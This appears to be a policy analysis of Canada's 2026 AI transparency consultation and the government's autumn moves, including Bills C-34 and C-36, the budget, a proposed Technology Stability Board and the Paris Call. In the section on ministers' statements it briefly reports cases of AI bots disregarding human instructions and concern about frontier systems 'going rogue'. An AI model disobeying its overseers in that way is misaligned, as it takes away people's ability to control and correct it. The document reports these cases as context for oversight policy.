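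OpenMedia also wants a strong, independent regulator. It objected that the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission proposed in Bill C-36 would sit within a ministry whose main interest is promoting AI investment. This objection fits AIDA's commissioner, who would have been an ISED official, better than the new Commission, whose members Cabinet could remove only for cause. Still, Cabinet would choose those members, while the Privacy Commissioner answers to Parliament. Moving private-sector privacy to the Commission would therefore make the regulator somewhat less independent. OpenMedia wants the Privacy Commissioner to keep enforcing privacy rules on AI.

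### When should people see a label or a notice?

The CBA opposes labelling every use of AI. It would require disclosure only when AI-generated or AI-altered content appears where people would reasonably take it as authentic. For example, a real estate agent would have to label a photograph of a kitchen if AI had added a marble counter, but not if AI had only brightened the picture.

The CBA also prefers tiered labels to a single "contains AI" tag. One tier might cover wholly AI-generated images and another real photographs with significant alterations. Tiers would tell viewers more about how an image was made and avoid the complaint that photographers made about Meta's original label.

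The CBA's test requires somebody to predict how people will understand the content, and that prediction can be wrong or self-serving. An artist could post an AI-generated picture of Parliament Hill under water as an obvious joke, and a stranger could repost it during a real flood without saying it was a joke. The agent who added the counter has a financial reason to decide that no buyer would be misled. A rule that covers everything an image generator produces avoids both problems, because the software can mark each image automatically without judging its context.

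Some people also care how a work was made even if it doesn't misrepresent anything. A reader may buy a novel because she wants to know how another person sees the world. The CBA's test might not require the publisher to tell her that a model wrote the novel, unless putting an author's name on it counts as presenting it as authentic.

OpenMedia said that content of uncertain origin or unclear quality erodes confidence in online spaces, and that "AI slop", or mass-produced AI content, makes this worse. This concern was broader than deception by individual images or videos. For example, if fifty AI-written recipes fill the first pages of a search, it becomes hard to find one that a cook has tried, even if no single recipe misleads anyone.

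OpenMedia recommended visible and invisible watermarks, provenance metadata, and a standard set of icons and categories. It also wanted the government to promote provenance records, using the C2PA standard, for content that people made without AI. A news photographer could then show where a picture came from, even if scammers refused to label their fakes. But readers might start to distrust any picture without a record, including one a witness took on an older phone.

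The two groups may be closer than they seem. Both could probably accept something like the EU's mix of broad invisible marking and narrower visible labels, because the CBA's objection is much weaker against marks that only software can read. That mix would not satisfy people who want to see at a glance whether AI wrote a novel, though booksellers could choose to display that information.

OpenMedia also worried about disclosure fatigue in people's interactions with AI. It would reserve notices for consequential decisions, uses of data, and points where the person can turn to a human or appeal. The CBA said people need to know when they are dealing with AI rather than a person, particularly when their rights may be affected and in medical, financial, legal, employment and public service settings. It also wanted extra protection for minors and vulnerable users.

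These approaches could lead to notices at different times. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer when a branch opens and then takes her loan application. Under the CBA's approach, the bank might have to give notice from the first message because the setting is financial. Under OpenMedia's approach, the notice would likely come when the loan application begins, with a way to reach an employee. The later notice would be more useful to the customer because she could act on it, but the earlier one is simpler for the bank to build. Giving both would cause little fatigue if they were short.

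### Which works did developers use?

Geist's second pillar, on training data, deals with a conflict that began well before the consultation. The June strategy never used the word "copyright", even though Solomon had promised the previous summer to address the subject (Global News, *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*, 2026). News and cultural groups then called on the government to take a stand on how AI systems use copyrighted content (Karadeglija, *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy*, 2026).

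In a federal consultation on copyright and generative AI in 2023 and 2024, creators had already asked for consent, credit and payment. Technology companies had asked for an exception that would let them copy works without a licence for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections. In November 2024, several Canadian news organizations sued OpenAI in an Ontario court for using their articles. OpenAI answered that it trained its models on publicly available data and that its practices were based on fair use.

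For creators, disclosure is a step towards getting paid. The effect of AI on creators was also among the main concerns of OpenMedia's supporters in its 2025 survey.

Besides wanting to protect trade secrets, developers can object that they may not have a list of works to publish, because their records generally identify files and web pages. The lyrics to one song may appear on hundreds of fan sites, often without the songwriter's name, so a developer would have to work out what each page contained and who owned it. A tool for searching the data would avoid much of this effort, because the songwriter could search for her own lyrics.

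The usefulness of disclosure also depends on whether Parliament or the courts decide that developers need licences for training. If they do, creators could hardly enforce that requirement without knowing what was in the data. If they don't, a list of the data would do little to get the songwriter paid, though businesses could still use it to compare models.

In principle, the government could require disclosure before deciding who should pay whom. Developers are unlikely to see this as neutral, because the disclosures could give creators evidence for lawsuits over existing models. Limiting the duty to future models would reduce that objection, but it would also leave out the copying that many creators are angriest about.

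### Who should receive incident reports?

The CBA supported a framework for reporting AI incidents but wanted the government to coordinate it with existing reporting rules for particular industries and for privacy breaches. It was concerned that overlapping or low-value reports could hide the incidents that most need attention.

Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling assistant cancels urgent appointments and exposes patients' records. A privacy regulator needs to know about the records and health authorities about the appointments, while an AI safety body would want to know about both in case the same software is failing elsewhere. If the government just added a new reporting duty, the hospital might have to fill in three forms with different definitions and deadlines while still rebooking patients. With a coordinated system, it could file one report that went to everyone who needed it.

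Somebody would still have to run that system, and each candidate has a weakness:

- The Commission proposed in Bills C-34 and C-36 would have enforcement powers, but it does not exist yet, and its work would centre on online safety and privacy.
- CAISI already works on AI safety, and companies might be more candid with a body that can't fine them. But it has no power to make them report.
- Existing regulators know their own industries but could easily miss a fault that affects both a bank and a hospital.

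CAISI could collect the reports and analyse them for common causes, while the existing regulators kept their powers to investigate and impose penalties. This would fit the CBA's recommendation and would not have to wait for the Commission, though making reports compulsory would still take legislation.

#### Protection from liability

Ontario law already encourages hospitals to examine their mistakes frankly without preventing injured patients from suing. The Quality of Care Information Protection Act generally keeps a hospital committee's review of an incident out of court, but not the facts of what happened to the patient. A similar rule for AI would let a developer speculate openly about the cause of a failure, while people harmed by the system could still obtain its logs.

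Parliament might not be able to copy that rule for the whole country. Most negligence and contract claims fall under provincial law, so a federal limit on the evidence in those cases could face a constitutional challenge. Parliament could more easily bar the use of voluntary reports in federal enforcement.

### Who answers for an AI agent?

The CBA called for a clear division of responsibility for AI agents between deployers and platforms, rules on how long to keep records, and due-diligence duties for businesses. It was particularly concerned about agents that need more personal information than someone would voluntarily disclose in a single interaction. Someone booking a flight on a website enters her travel dates, passport details and card number, but an agent booking it for her might also search her email and calendar and come across medical appointments or messages from her employer.

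Longer retention periods improve accountability but reduce privacy. If the agent books two flights by mistake, the traveller may not notice until her card statement arrives a month later, so deleting the log after 30 days could destroy her evidence. In Ontario, people generally have two years to bring a civil claim. Keeping everything for that long would give the operator a large archive of her private life, which hackers could steal and police could demand.

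The operator could instead keep a record of the agent's actions for two years and delete the emails it read much sooner. The record would normally be enough to show that the agent had booked two flights, but it might not show why if the cause was a confusing email that the operator had already deleted. Longer retention would also make Geist's third pillar more valuable, because the public would have more reason to know how often governments ask for these records.

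### Testing Geist's claims about the two bills

Geist argued that Bill C-36 is unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. The bill's new regulator depends on Bill C-34, and Florian Martin-Bariteau had estimated that setting up the regulator would take at least 18 months after C-34 passed.

The regulator could be ready around the end of 2028 if both bills passed in the middle of 2027, or around the end of 2029 if they passed in the middle of 2028. Companies may also get time to prepare once the privacy bill passes. Quebec adopted its rule on automated decisions in September 2021 and brought it into force two years later. With a similar delay, a privacy bill that passed at the end of 2027 would not take effect until the end of 2029.

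Geist's date is therefore plausible, but it depends on the bill passing slowly, a long transition or some of both. Some companies might also act early. A national insurer that already explains automated decisions to customers in Quebec, for instance, could do the same elsewhere at little extra cost. But a general election is due by October 2029, and if the bill died before then, even 2030 would be optimistic. Whenever the bill took effect, companies would still not have to tell people about each automated decision.

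Geist also claimed that the labelling duty in Bill C-34 "does not fully address" the problem of identifying synthetic content that can mislead. The bill takes some account of misleading content, since it defines synthetic content by whether people are likely to mistake it for an authentic recording, but the duty has large gaps. The table applies the duty to several ways of spreading a false rumour that a bank is about to fail.

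| How the rumour spreads | Would the bill require a label? |
|---|---|
| A realistic fake video of the bank's chief executive on a large social media platform | Probably, if it meets criteria that the Commission has yet to write and labelling is reasonable |
| The same video in a private group chat | No, because the bill exempts private messaging |
| The same video on a small forum | Only if Cabinet has designated the forum because of its risks |
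| An AI-written news article on any platform | No, because the definition excludes text |
| A real video of a queue outside the bank ten years ago, presented as today's | No, because the recording is authentic |

These examples fit Geist's claim well. A general AI labelling law could cover the article and the fake video in the group chat, if developers had to mark their tools' output. It could not cover the old video of the queue, which did not involve AI. Provenance records like those OpenMedia favours might help with that video by showing the date of the recording.

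### Where the submissions agree

Geist, the CBA and OpenMedia all think Canada should do more to help people find out when AI is involved in something that matters to them. Geist described transparency as the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation. That is probably true of the general idea, but the three still disagree substantially about what a law should require. The CBA would accept far fewer labels than OpenMedia, and OpenMedia doubts that disclosure can protect people who have no real choice about using AI.

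Both the CBA and OpenMedia also want better public education about AI and support common standards, though OpenMedia's recommendation focuses on showing where content came from. The government could fund that work without waiting for a new act.

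## September to December 2026: what the government signalled next

In the ten weeks after submissions closed, the government announced no new step specifically about AI transparency. Its only promise about the consultation was ISED's July commitment to review the submissions and publish a "What We Heard" report, for which the department gave no date. By early December the department did not appear to have published the report, a timetable or a transparency bill.

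Solomon spoke often about AI safety that fall, but mainly about two other projects: the regulator that Bills C-34 and C-36 would create, and an international body for the most powerful AI models. By the last week of the consultation, warnings about AI and documented cases of bots disregarding human instructions had caused alarm around the world, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). ISED had written its consultation questions two months earlier, and many dealt with more ordinary problems, such as a shopping agent that orders too much.

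### A regulator "with teeth"

On 16 September, a week before the deadline for submissions, Solomon told the ALL IN conference in Montreal that Canada was setting up "a regulator with teeth". He said it would do more than "name and shame" big technology companies because it could hold them to account with "billions of dollars in fines". BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) reported the speech.

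A billion-dollar penalty is realistic for only a few companies. The main penalty in both bills is capped at the greater of $10 million and 3 percent of global revenue, so it can reach a billion dollars only when a company's revenue exceeds about $33 billion. Meta's 2024 revenue was roughly US$164 billion, and 3 percent of that is almost US$5 billion. The formula could be harder on small firms relative to their revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue would face a maximum penalty of $10 million, a fifth of its revenue.

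Solomon also said this would happen "for the first time in Canadian history". The Competition Act already allows penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue in some cases, though only a tribunal or court can impose them. His claim is more accurate for privacy law. When the privacy watchdog found that Elon Musk's X had broken the law over deepfakes made with the Grok chatbot, it had no power to fine the company.

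The new regulator could fine companies only for breaking duties that Parliament had imposed on them. It could not fine a developer for refusing to describe its training data, because neither bill requires that disclosure.

#### The money in the budget

Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, sets aside $176 million over five years for the regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to Nichols (2026) in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*. That averages about $35 million a year.

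Only Bill C-36 would give the Commission that name, so the government seems to have budgeted assuming that both bills will pass. The money can't create the Commission, but it could shorten the wait after the bills pass if officials use some of it to prepare.

AI governance is a small part of a larger program in the budget. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada's technology strategy* (2026) led with financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity and also mentioned funding for digital regulation and AI governance. *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), a commentary for the Canadian Shield Institute, identified $1 billion for government IT projects as the largest new spending on digital systems. That is nearly six times the Commission's five-year funding.

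The budget's security chapter, *A safe and sovereign Canada* (Government of Canada, 2026), opens with a list of new measures that includes making online spaces safer and protecting children, but not AI transparency. A list of highlights can omit smaller items, so the budget may still include money for transparency, but the government evidently did not consider it a headline measure. The same chapter lists stronger privacy protections among the actions the government has "already taken", although Bill C-36 had not become law.

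### The Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, Carney said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September. On 22 September, he raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

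The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after losses on American mortgages had spread to banks around the world. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union belong to it. Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The board's members agree on common standards, apply them at home through their own regulators, and review one another's progress, but the board itself can't pass laws or fine banks.

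In 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a common format for financial firms to report problems such as cyberattacks and system failures, a project that closely resembles what ISED asked about incidents. A bank that operates in ten countries can then give each regulator comparable information, and the regulators can see more easily whether they are looking at the same attack.

A similar format for AI could show that hospitals in Halifax and Lyon were having trouble with the same model. Without it, each country might treat its own case as an isolated mistake.

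#### Testing models or coordinating the testers

Solomon's descriptions of the board have varied. On 22 September he said it would evaluate AI models before their release. In Vancouver on 10 November he called it an "international cooperative mechanism" through which countries would work together on model testing, evaluation, incident reporting and model release, according to *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026).

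The Vancouver version is closer to the financial model, in which the Financial Stability Board leaves the examination of individual banks to national regulators. An AI board that tested models itself would need expert staff, a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models. A board that coordinated national testers would cost less, but it would depend on what those testers could see.

Canada already takes part in an international network of government AI testing bodies, which has jointly tested models. The new board would presumably add political weight and a channel for incident reports. It could also give governments a place to discuss whether a company should release a model, a question that goes well beyond transparency.

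#### What Canada could bring to it

Financial regulators already have legal powers when they meet at their board. Canada's bank regulator can demand a bank's records and share what it learns with foreign counterparts under agreed conditions. No Canadian body can make OpenAI hand over an unreleased model or report a serious incident. Canada could therefore contribute only what companies volunteered, what CAISI found by testing the models it could get, and what existing regulators happened to learn, for example from a medical device maker.

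A domestic reporting law would fix some of that, so the board strengthens the case for acting on the incident questions in ISED's consultation. But it could also give the government a reason to wait. ISED asked how to keep Canadian rules consistent with foreign ones, and a government negotiating an international format might not want to impose its own first. Waiting would spare Canadian companies from switching formats later, but incidents would go unreported in the meantime.

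The United States is the largest obstacle to international oversight of AI. On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the United Nations calling for stronger oversight, while the US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Most of the leading developers are American. In June 2025, Solomon had argued that international attempts to constrain AI failed because the United States and China would not accept limits. By September 2026 he was promoting an international effort, even though the American position had not softened.

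A board without the United States could still be useful if American companies joined voluntarily, but it would have little leverage over a company that stopped cooperating after an embarrassing test result.

On 23 September, the day the consultation closed, reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leadership role. He said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed rules on chatbots. Those rules concern how chatbots interact with users and would not require developers to submit models for testing before release.

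He also called Canada "very leading" because of a $150 million investment in the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal researcher who is trying to build an AI system designed to be unable to act against human intentions. paNOW attributed the whole investment to Canada, while Jäger wrote that it came from Canada and Germany.

#### The domestic response

Solomon gave his fullest public account of the government's plans that fall at the Vancouver press conference. When Jäger asked about safeguards, Solomon said that Canada already regulates some AI, such as medical devices, which need approval before sale. He called the risk that a frontier system "goes rogue" a real concern and said there was both "a domestic response" and "an international response".

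The domestic response consisted of the privacy legislation, the new regulator and CAISI. Solomon said the government had invested "another $50 million" in the institute. The June strategy had left unclear whether the sum it gave was in addition to the original funding, and "another" suggests that it was. Solomon said CAISI's work included incident reporting and model testing, evaluation and release. He also said Canada was working with the United Kingdom to track alignment problems, in which an AI system does something its makers did not intend.

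Solomon mentioned incident reporting just after ISED had asked the public whether Canada needed a system for it and who should run one. He may have meant that CAISI studies incidents or helps design reporting methods. If he meant that CAISI will receive reports, those would be voluntary.

The minister did not list labels on AI-generated content, notices from ordinary customer-service bots or records of what AI agents do. He was answering a question about frontier AI and had no particular reason to mention watermarks, so the omission is weak evidence that the government has lost interest in them. But it does suggest which subjects had his attention.

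Solomon returned to the international plan on 3 December at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. He told reporters that Canada believed countries needed to set something up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reported that he and Carney had both been promoting the idea abroad. The government does not appear to have announced a start date, a budget or any founding members.

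### The Paris Call

Canada signed one international document in the fall, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, the day before Solomon spoke in Vancouver, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

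Signatories promise outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model and still say it was keeping its promise. The text also has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

The promise on alerts is hard to keep without a general duty to report incidents, because the government can only pass on incidents it hears about. The Paris Call does not oblige Canada to pass a reporting law, but having signed it, the government would find it awkward to conclude from the consultation that no reporting system was needed.

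Incident reporting came up in Solomon's account of CAISI, in his plans for the Technology Stability Board and in the Paris Call. Judging by what ministers chose to talk about, it looks like the one of ISED's five topics on which the government is most likely to act beyond its existing bills. It is unclear whether reporting would be mandatory, because CAISI, the board and the Paris Call could all rely on voluntary reports.

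### Bill C-34 reaches committee

Parliament spent much more time on Bill C-34 than it had before the summer. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) covers three days of House debate in October, including the 29 October sitting (House of Commons of Canada, *Debates (Hansard) No. 158*, 2026). By 5 November the bill was before the House heritage committee, which in April had called for mandatory AI labels. The committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November.

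Sixteen hours is about eight ordinary meetings, whereas the industry committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 and never reached its AI provisions. The shorter schedule makes Bill C-34 more likely to pass but leaves less time to examine the parts that attract little attention.

#### What MPs argued about

The ban on accounts for children under 16 dominated the debate. Even government MPs described it differently, with Kevin Lamoureux calling it a ban and Brendan Hanley calling it "an earned exemption model" because a platform could avoid it by satisfying the regulator that its service was safe. Geist objected that the bill has no criteria for an exemption and that the regulator doesn't exist yet, so the ban would come first and the exemptions later, if at all.

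MPs also argued about how much the bill leaves to regulations. One MP defended this by saying that a bill covering every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible. Geist told the committee on 1 December that the bill left 50 key decisions for later, 19 to Cabinet and 31 to the Commission (Geist 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

The labelling duty also depends on future regulations, but Parliament could set a basic rule by adding one sentence to the act, for example that viewers must be able to see a label without opening a menu.

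#### The amendments under discussion

Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, told the committee repeatedly that he was "open to amendments". MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on a Canadian media policy blog, pointed out that ministers always say this and rarely mean it. The government has a majority, so it can vote down any change it dislikes. The main proposals were:

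- Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary suggested delaying the age ban until the Commission can review platforms' safety plans.
- Laidlaw also wanted the act to specify that safety plans must cover addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and "interactive safeguards".
- Geist recommended removing the ban, putting safety standards in the act and restricting young people's access only to platforms that fail to meet them.
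- The Conservatives wanted a stricter definition of hate content, closer to the one in criminal law.
- Miller was interested in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox.

None of these would directly change the labelling duty or the rule against chatbots posing as humans. Laidlaw's list for safety plans comes closest to AI transparency. Makers of regulated chatbots would have to file plans too, so depending on the wording, the maker of a companion chatbot might have to explain what it does to stop users from becoming dependent on the chatbot. Parents would then learn more from the published version of the plan than the current bill guarantees.

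The committee could still improve transparency, but amendments at this stage have to stay within the principle of the bill. A requirement that regulated chatbots identify themselves at the start of a conversation would probably fit. Requiring every developer of an image generator to add a watermark would be harder to fit into a bill about services that people use to communicate. A duty to report failures in hiring software would almost certainly be out of order.

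#### The steps that remain

On 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The bill must then go through the report stage, third reading and the Senate. With a majority in the House, the government could plausibly pass the bill by the summer of 2027, although the Senate might take longer or send it back with changes.

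The duties would take longer still. Geist quoted Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who said the government expected to need 12 to 18 months, or more, to appoint the regulator and prepare it to make rules and issue guidance. On that timeline, if the bill passed in mid-2027, labelling rules would come in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

Labels may not be the Commission's first job, either. Large platforms would lose their youngest users every day until the Commission approved their safety plans, so they would press it to review the plans first. The budget money might help it do both at once, but a new regulator with three to five members is likely to start with whatever causes the loudest complaints.

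A court challenge could cause further delay. Geist told the committee that France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar age law in August, partly because it gave parents no say. If a Canadian court struck down the age ban, it could probably leave the chatbot and labelling rules in force, since neither depends on users' ages.

### Bill C-36 waits

Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, wrote on 19 September that the fall session would decide the fate of the privacy bill, which had received first reading on 15 June. There is no clear sign that the session decided it or that the bill got past first reading. On 10 November, Solomon was still describing it as legislation he had tabled.

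He told reporters in Vancouver that the bill would stop surveillance pricing, give people a right to deletion and let them take down AI deepfakes, but its text is less definite on all three.

One possible reason for the delay is that Bill C-36 relies on the regulator that Bill C-34 would create, so the government may prefer to pass C-34 first, though it has not said so. The right to an explanation of an automated decision therefore depends on both bills, and C-36, which contains it, appears to be further behind.

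Because the bill is moving slowly, ISED will have the results of its consultation before MPs amend the bill, unless the summary is very late or the bill speeds up. That helps people who want stronger transparency rules, since a committee could then add a duty to tell people about each significant automated decision even if they don't ask, as Quebec does. This duty would fit within a privacy bill and would not require a separate AI act.

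### When the summary might appear

ISED's last AI consultation gives a rough guide to when the results might appear. It closed on 31 October 2025, and the government published the results 94 days later, on 2 February 2026. The same interval from 23 September ends on 26 December 2026. Departments seldom publish reports over the holidays, so January 2027 is a reasonable estimate if ISED works at the same speed.

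This estimate relies on a single case, and the summary may come out earlier or later than it suggests. ISED may have fewer answers to read than the 64,600 it received in 2025, and it may again use AI to process them. But the 2025 consultation fed into a strategy that the minister had publicly promised and wanted quickly, while nothing in particular depends on this summary. ISED has also been much slower in the past. The summary of the government's consultation on copyright and generative AI came out about 13 months after the consultation closed in January 2024. At that pace, the transparency summary would come out in the fall of 2027.

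Publishing a summary would also not mean the government had decided what to do. After the 2025 consultation closed, the government took seven months to launch its strategy and introduce the two bills. The same interval this time would end in late April 2027. Introducing a transparency bill by then would be quick, because ministers would first have to choose a policy, approve it in Cabinet and have lawyers draft the bill. Guidance, a new voluntary code or funding for standards could come sooner.

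The table sorts the government's position in early December by how firm it was.

| Status | Next step | Basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Publish a What We Heard report | ISED's consultation page, July | A date |
| Commitment | Spend $176 million over five years on the new Commission | Budget, 5 November | Passage of the bills that would create and rename it |
| Commitment, without deadlines | Share alerts about serious incidents; support outside testing "where appropriate" | Paris Call, 9 November | A Canadian definition of a serious incident and a way to learn of one |
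| Statement of intent | Set up a regulator "with teeth" | Solomon, 16 September and 10 November | Powers over AI systems outside the two bills |
| Statement of intent | Create a Technology Stability Board | Carney and Solomon, September to December | Members, budget, start date and agreement from the United States |
| Statement of intent | Consider amendments to Bill C-34 | Miller, 1 December | Any named change to the labelling or chatbot disclosure rules |
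| Inference | The summary appears around January 2027 | The 94-day wait after the 2025 consultation | Any confirmation from ISED |
| Inference | Incident reporting is the likeliest subject of further action | Its place in the Paris Call and Solomon's plans | A decision on whether reports would be compulsory |
| Inference | A transparency bill is unlikely before late spring 2027 | The steps that normally come before a bill | A decision to legislate at all |
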